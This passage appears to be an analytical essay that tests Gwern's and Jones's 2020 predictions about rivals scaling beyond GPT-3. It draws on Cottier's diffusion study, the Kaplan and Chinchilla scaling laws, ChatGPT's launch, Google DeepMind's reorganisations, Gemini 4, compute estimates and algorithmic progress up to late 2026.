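Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied how models like GPT-3 spread among developers. His report, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers nine models, including GPT-3. He spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly in 2022, working from public sources and from interviews or emails with about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, learned by predicting text and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train.

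By Cottier's count, a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, existed after seven months, but Meta published the first successful deliberate replication, OPT-175B, only after 23 months. EleutherAI had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had reached only 20 billion parameters. Most other developers were not trying to copy GPT-3 exactly. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the study, explains that they arrived at similar models by making small changes to published methods.

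Cottier names the cost of compute as the main obstacle, followed by scarce engineering expertise. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12m, with a 90% confidence interval of $5m to $33m, and that trial runs and failures brought the total to about $49m. Two years later, Meta spent about $6m in total, helped by better chips and by software that others had shared.

Google and DeepMind had the chips, the engineers and the data. Cottier concludes that before GPT-3 they lacked "the insight of how useful GPT-3-like models are", and of how predictably scaling would improve them. This supports Gwern's fifth claim as it applies to those two labs, since even $49m is only around 0.1% of Google's annual spending on research and capital investment at the time. For a university or a small startup, money was a real barrier, however convinced it was that scaling would work.

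But a rival can get a missing insight from a published paper more easily than it can get courage. One published result seems to have been enough to get DeepMind started within months, although Gwern had written that no amount of money could cure the rivals' lack of conviction. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws, someone else would have discovered one or the other about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. Cottier warns that many of the study's conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on evidence, and this guess is surely one of them.

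The study also helps explain why outsiders misjudged DeepMind. Cottier estimates that the lab published the Gopher paper nine months later than it could have, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

### Jones retracts the forecast

Gopher was still secret when Jones withdrew the forecast of projects 100 times larger than GPT-3. Nine months after Jones posted *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a reader observed that models with many more parameters had appeared, but that nobody had publicised one using anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. Knowing about Gopher would hardly have changed this assessment, since Gopher used only 1.6 times GPT-3's compute.

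Jones blamed the error partly on assuming that others would react the same way. After GPT-3, Jones had dropped everything to work on AI safety, and knew of nobody else who had done so, even in circles where one might expect it. Jones still believed in the overhang, because companies could afford far larger projects. But "convincing the people with those budgets" was much harder than Jones had thought, and Jones was "not unhappy about this".

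Jones still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger than GPT-3 within 18 months. PaLM came close a year later, with eight times GPT-3's compute.

Gwern saw the same lack of larger models as vindication. Some had imitated GPT-3, as expected, but nobody had gone far beyond it. Gwern's explanation was that nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in scaling or wanted to commit the resources. In Gwern's view, GPT-3 had reached the limit of an ordinary corporate research budget, and the next big step would cost perhaps a tenth of what a drug company loses on one failed drug.

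This reading is hard to disprove, because it counts companies that built nothing as disbelievers and companies that built something of GPT-3's size as imitators. Gwern never doubted that OpenAI believed in scaling, yet it too published nothing much larger than GPT-3 in these two years. Gwern's explanation was that OpenAI was relying on its past success while it turned into a software business. That may be true, but if even a company that believed in scaling did not go much further, disbelief cannot be the whole reason the others didn't. Scarce chips and the difficulty of linking them, both on Jones's original list of obstacles, could have held everyone back.

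If a company had approved a run 100 times larger and then failed to get the chips, that would have been good evidence against Gwern, though outsiders would rarely hear of such a case. A dated forecast would have been a fairer test. If Gwern had predicted that neither Google lab would train a dense model with more compute than GPT-3 before 2022, Gopher would have proved the forecast wrong before the end of 2020.

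### The predicted breakdown

The breakdown that had puzzled Jones, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, was also a technical reason to hesitate. A commenter on Jones's post argued that GPT-3 was already close to that point and that the real limit was data.

The prediction comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), where Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their trends could not both continue:

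- If developers spend compute in the recommended way, the loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.050), where C is compute.
- A given amount of data sets a floor under the loss, and that floor falls in proportion to D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger network, so D grew only as C^0.26. The floor therefore fell only as C^(−0.025) (0.26 × 0.095 is about 0.025). The loss was falling faster than the floor, so it would eventually reach it. They expected this to happen at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7, and speculated that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3's loss was already about 1.73, though on slightly different data.

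Besides the argument about longer passages, Gwern replied that GPT-3 was still exactly on the old curve, and that reaching the crossing might only mean moving to a slower curve that needs more data. But Gwern's range for the crossing, 10,000 to 1,000,000 petaflop/s-days, was too favourable. Kaplan and colleagues had allowed for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3 was already inside it.

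In October 2020, OpenAI researchers returned to the puzzle in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They still could not say which trend would stop holding, though they suggested that the best balance between network size and data might eventually change.

In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, after training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Kaplan's team had concluded that size should grow faster than data, partly because of how they set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Developers normally lower it gradually over the planned length of a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than a run planned for that length would have reached. This made training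 on less data look less effective than it is.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. A larger network shrinks only the middle term. Gopher saw as many tokens as GPT-3, so all of its extra compute went into that term. Chinchilla tested the alternative by spending about the same budget as Gopher on a network a quarter of the size:

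| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6 × parameters × tokens | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175bn | 300bn | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3,650 |
| Gopher | 280bn | 300bn | 1.1 | 5.04 × 10^23 | 5,830 |
| Chinchilla | 70bn | 1.4tn | 20 | 5.88 × 10^23 | 6,810 |

The formula slightly understates Gopher's training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 5.76 × 10^23 operations. Rae and colleagues put it at 6.31 × 10^23 because they include calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.

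Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. It also beat GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG. Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on about half a token per parameter and used nearly 50% more compute than Chinchilla. Most of GPT-3's followers had copied its training length of 300 billion tokens, which was too short for models of their size.

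The result also removes most of the predicted breakdown. If tokens grow as C^0.5, the floor falls as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the loss itself, so the two trends hardly conflict. PaLM's training used about 29,000 petaflop/s-days, nearly three times the supposed limit. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists tasks on which a PaLM model succeeded after all earlier models had scored near chance, though the list includes successes by PaLM's smaller versions.

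So Gwern was right that GPT-3 was not near the limit of scaling, and the commenter was right that data mattered more than most people thought. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute needs a model of about 510 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the amount of text Jones had expected a run 1,000 times larger to need. That much text did exist. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta later trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens. That is more than ten times what Chinchilla's rule recommends for a model of that size, but the rule only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, and a small model takes less compute to run. In 2022 Gwern predicted that PaLM would have the highest parameter count of any dense model.

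### Gwern's reassessment in 2022

Two years after the comment, a reader asked whether Gwern now considered Google Brain, DeepMind or FAIR, Facebook's AI lab, fully "scale-pilled". Gwern answered that Google Brain and DeepMind had both "moved enormously towards scaling" and had enthusiastic internal supporters of it. Gwern thought DeepMind had changed fairly quickly, judging by when it seemed to have started Gopher, and Google Brain perhaps somewhat more slowly. Gwern had not "really expected otherwise", given how many results had followed GPT-3. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the original comment, which called the same labs too hidebound to admit fault until it was too late.

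Gwern now thought the labs' leadership was the bigger constraint. Neither lab seemed able to ship a product the public could see, and researchers kept leaving for startups where they could ship one.

FAIR still puzzled Gwern. Its researchers were "certainly not stupid or blind", its parent company was buying large amounts of hardware, and its most interesting work depended on scale. But Yann LeCun, its best-known scientist, scoffed at scaling and proposed an elaborate modular design inspired by neuroscience, much like the plan Gwern had once ascribed to DeepMind. Gwern suspected that LeCun's views discouraged others at FAIR from openly proposing to scale up.

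Even so, Meta's AI researchers had completed the first deliberate replication of GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that their model performed comparably to GPT-3 for a seventh of the carbon footprint, and they published a logbook of their hardware problems. Gwern thought FAIR, Meta's AI lab, was taking up scaling reluctantly, because it needed publishable results and systems that met Mark Zuckerberg's plans.

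## Late 2022 to December 2026: ChatGPT, Google's reorganisation and the present position

In mid-2022 Gwern predicted that the big technology companies would be "too terrified of PR" to let people use their language models directly. The models would stay behind the scenes, reordering search results or giving answers that were obviously correct, while startups built the striking applications. The prediction fairly described Google, which had let almost nobody outside the company try Meena or LaMDA, but it held for only about six months.

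On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free website. It ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI had sold developers access to similar models since January, but this time a million people signed up within five days. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December, and in February 2023 they announced a rival chatbot, Bard. Bard's first advertisement included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100bn of its market value in a day. Sergey Brin later said that Google had feared this kind of embarrassment. Google still opened Bard to the public in March.

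Gwern later called the forecast "the most important wrong prediction" in the 2022 essay. In Gwern's view, ChatGPT was a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies into dropping their guardrails, and such moments are impossible to predict. Nobody at OpenAI had expected a somewhat better model with a more convenient website to become so popular. This unpredictability excuses the forecast's timing more than its reasoning, which treated the companies' fear of bad publicity as permanent. A stronger fear could override it, and after ChatGPT Google was afraid of losing its search users. The forecast was right about startups, since one did build the application that mattered.

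The episode also weakens the fifth claim, that no amount of money could fix the rivals' lack of conviction. Google's executives did not need to accept a theory of intelligence in order to copy a product that millions of people were using.

### The merger, and whether it was a bet

In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged Google Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory, Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran it, and Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist. The merger ended the division of chips and people that Dean had complained about in his memo. The new laboratory's main project was Gemini, a family of large models that Google would put into its search engine, office software and chatbot.

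According to Gwern, Pichai ordered the merger and told DeepMind to concentrate on a "ChatGPT-killer", which ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. Gwern had hoped to see a much larger version. So DeepMind gave up brain-inspired modules for scaling, but it also gave up a scaling project of its own because Google needed a different one.

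Gwern's third claim was that DeepMind would never "bet the company". Gemini came close to such a bet for the laboratory, though Pichai made it, not Hassabis. It was not one for Alphabet, whose capital spending rose from about $31bn in 2022 to about $91bn in 2025 but stayed below the cash its existing businesses brought in. If Gemini had failed, Alphabet would have had a few bad years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a far bigger risk. Epoch AI, using figures that Anthropic projected near the end of 2025, puts the company's revenue for the year at $4.5bn and its total expenses at $9.7bn, including $4.1bn for training models. A company that spends nine-tenths of its revenue on training may not survive if the models disappoint.

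The third claim was wrong about the pace. Gwern had expected DeepMind to be easygoing for another decade or two because Google's cash was safe. ChatGPT then threatened the source of that cash, which put DeepMind under about as much time pressure as anyone else.

### "Until it's too late"

The sixth claim was that rivals would not try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on many of the standard tests. Within two weeks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red", almost exactly three years after Google had declared one about ChatGPT. In a memo to staff he postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that people could concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

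Google lost the lead. In May 2026 Pichai promised the next major model for June, but it never came out (Mills 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google kept releasing smaller, cheaper models while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead. Noam Shazeer, by then one of Gemini's leaders, left for OpenAI in June, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic.

On 5 August Alphabet reorganised the laboratory again. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, reporting to Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Dean left the same day, after 27 years, to found a company that will try to automate research in machine learning and other sciences. Those who joined him include Quoc Le, whose group Gwern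 had said "occasionally surprises you", and Oriol Vinyals, who had said in 2021 that scale was not the only way to go.

Hassabis gave a reason other than the delays. eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that matches human thinking, felt "close at hand", and that he wanted time for "the big picture". Both reasons may be true. He had long divided his time between Gemini and scientific work such as Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Investors took the announcement as bad news, and Alphabet's shares closed 4% lower.

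Gwern's 2020 diagnosis does not explain this second lapse, because in 2026 Google had the chips and the money, and nobody in charge of Gemini doubted the value of scale. Gwern's warning about "tweaking and special sauce" explains it better. Axios had also reported in July that low morale among DeepMind's staff was part of the reason for the delay.

The recovery took less than two months. On 30 September Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. That score was level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's last model of comparable rank. Gemini 4 Argon was also cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra, but only because of a launch discount. At the full price, each task would cost about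 a fifth more.

Argon went on general sale in mid-October. APPSO's *Gemini 4发布！性价比“斩杀”GPT-6和Opus 5.5，重回御三家* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points as well, and ranks Argon first on an index of economically important work but fifth on a leaderboard for agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Bloomberg had reported that some Google employees found the model lacking, which Google denied. Aleinikov's *Gemini 4 Carbon Review* (2026) reports that by the end of October a stronger version, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the Intelligence Index with 59 points, though Google had not released it to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

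With three companies so close together, it is hard to defend "too late" in any sense Gwern could have meant in 2020. Gwern's subject was who would build the most capable systems, and on that measure Google has caught up with OpenAI twice, the second time from well behind. A defender of the claim could still point out that Google lost the chance to own the chatbot market, and that ChatGPT is still the name most people know.

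Gwern's 2022 prediction about caution has also come partly true, though for a different reason. Google gave Argon first to people who defend computer systems, and took part in the US government's voluntary checks before release. A company that holds back a model in 2026 is more likely to worry about how people could misuse it than about a chatbot saying something foolish, which was the worry in 2022.

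### Where the conviction went

Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, the believers in scaling whom Gwern had named, have both left OpenAI.

Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year with several colleagues, including Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. These four were among the ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper, and Brown was also the first-named author of the GPT-3 paper. They needed only a few years and investors' money to build models as good as OpenAI's. This counts against the sixth claim in a way that Gwern did not consider. The rivals he listed were existing organisations whose leaders would have to change their minds about scaling, while Anthropic was a new company founded by people who already believed in it.

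Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found a chatbot company, came back in 2024 to help lead Gemini, and joined OpenAI in 2026.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded a small laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he divided the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research with very large computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do, so they can score highly on a difficult test and then fail at something simple. He still thought, as he had in 2020, that scaling had been the right approach for those five years. He also had an interest in the argument, because his company had far less compute than its rivals and could win only if ideas mattered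 more than compute.

By then Hassabis had largely come round to the case for scaling. At an Axios conference in December 2025 he said that developers must push the scaling of current systems to the maximum, because it would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he guessed that AGI would also need one or two more breakthroughs. He often mentions continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, as one of the gaps in current systems. Gwern predicted in 2022 that this would "just" happen when developers trained large models continuously, and has since added that research supports the idea but nobody yet uses it in practice.

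Gwern's 2020 description of Hassabis is still partly accurate. Hassabis still thinks something new has to be invented, and he still hedges. But the long list of modules is now one or two unknown ideas, and the timescale has gone from a decade or two of patient work to "close at hand". By late 2025 he and Sutskever held nearly the same position, which would have been hard to imagine from Gwern's comment.

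### The run a hundred times larger

The projects that Jones had expected from Google and Facebook within months, 100 times larger than GPT-3, would each have taken about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated the compute behind most of the large models that followed:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3's | Months after Jones's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
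| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 159 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 121 | 48 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,465 | 55 |

Gemini 1.0 Ultra was probably the first model to cross the threshold, 40 months after the post. Epoch AI rates its estimate for Ultra as low-precision because it rests partly on the model's test scores. If the true figure were 40% lower, Ultra would fall just under the threshold. Meta, Facebook's parent company, published enough detail about Llama 3.1 for a much firmer estimate. Jones therefore named the right companies but was more than three years early.

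Google scaled up faster after ChatGPT. Gemini Ultra used 20 times as much compute as PaLM and came only 20 months later. OpenAI did not need ChatGPT's success to prompt it to scale up, as it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. It was therefore already working on its next big step when Gwern suspected it of relying on past success.

### From tens of millions to hundreds of billions

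Gwern wrote in 2020 that rivals would have to start budgeting "tens of millions" of dollars for compute. That figure stayed accurate for a single model for surprisingly long. Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 417,000 petaflop/s-days. If training cost $30m, each petaflop/s-day cost roughly $70, much closer to Jones's speculative $25 than to the $1,000 he thought realistic. Four years of better chips account for much of the difference between $1,000 and $70.

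Other models cost more, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the most advanced ones at hundreds of millions of dollars each by 2025, with the cost growing 2.4-fold a year. But the largest change is in spending outside the final training run, on experiments and on serving customers. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433m in the whole of 2023. At the 2026 rate, it spends $30m in less than seven hours.

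The companies that build the data centres spend even more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies are expected to make nearly $700bn of capital investments in AI in 2026, including some leases and power contracts that will only matter later. Jones's 2020 figure for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together was about $100bn, including research.

The fifth claim was therefore right about the cost of matching GPT-3, which any of these companies could easily have afforded. But money turned out to be a bigger obstacle to staying competitive than conviction, and the necessary budgets are no longer trivial compared with those of Big Science.

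### Better algorithms, and what is left of the fourth claim

The fourth claim described a circle in which new abilities attract money, and the money pays for more scaling. Kaplan (2026), one of the discoverers of the scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, put much less weight on scaling in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports his statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. That threshold is about 320 times GPT-3's compute and less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which came out in early 2025.

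His colleague McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also argues that laws which apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP would not cover some powerful models, and says that Anthropic has since June recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

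Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that they could still have used more compute. Nesov's guess for Fable 5 is about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 950 times the training compute of GPT-3.

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually take the form of a yearly saving, the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. They vary widely:

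- An older study of the years 2012 to 2023 found a factor of about three, counting only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many different tests on one scale, arrives at about six.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025, by looking at the cheapest model to reach each level.

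The last range probably overstates progress at the frontier, because it is easier to reach a level that somebody else has already reached, especially for a developer who can train on the stronger model's answers. But even a factor of three a year compounds to 729 over the six years since GPT-3. That is more than twice the 320-fold growth in compute, and not far short of Nesov's 950.

These numbers do not refute the scaling hypothesis. An algorithm that saves two-thirds of the compute is valuable because more compute makes models more capable, and the researchers who measure such savings assume this. The networks are also still general ones that learn from large amounts of data. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and receives a reward for success. Gwern's comment had described something similar, a simple reinforcement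 learning algorithm running on top of a large Transformer. Mixtures of experts, which Gwern had dismissed as a distraction, became standard, though Gwern maintains that the versions in use by 2025 hardly resemble Google's early ones.

Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers have to test their ideas and most ideas fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI systems and compute means the chips available for experiments. A company with four times as many chips for experiments and the same amount of labour would progress about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic had also bought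 much more compute for its experiments. The exponents are assumptions, but Kaplan agrees that compute matters and calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

The circle Gwern described therefore continues, but much of the money now goes into the search for better algorithms and less into one enormous training run. This resembles the "weak scaling hypothesis" that Gwern attributed to DeepMind, except that DeepMind expected the search to produce the parts of a brain. At Anthropic, the search has mostly produced cheaper ways to train the kind of large general network that OpenAI was betting on.
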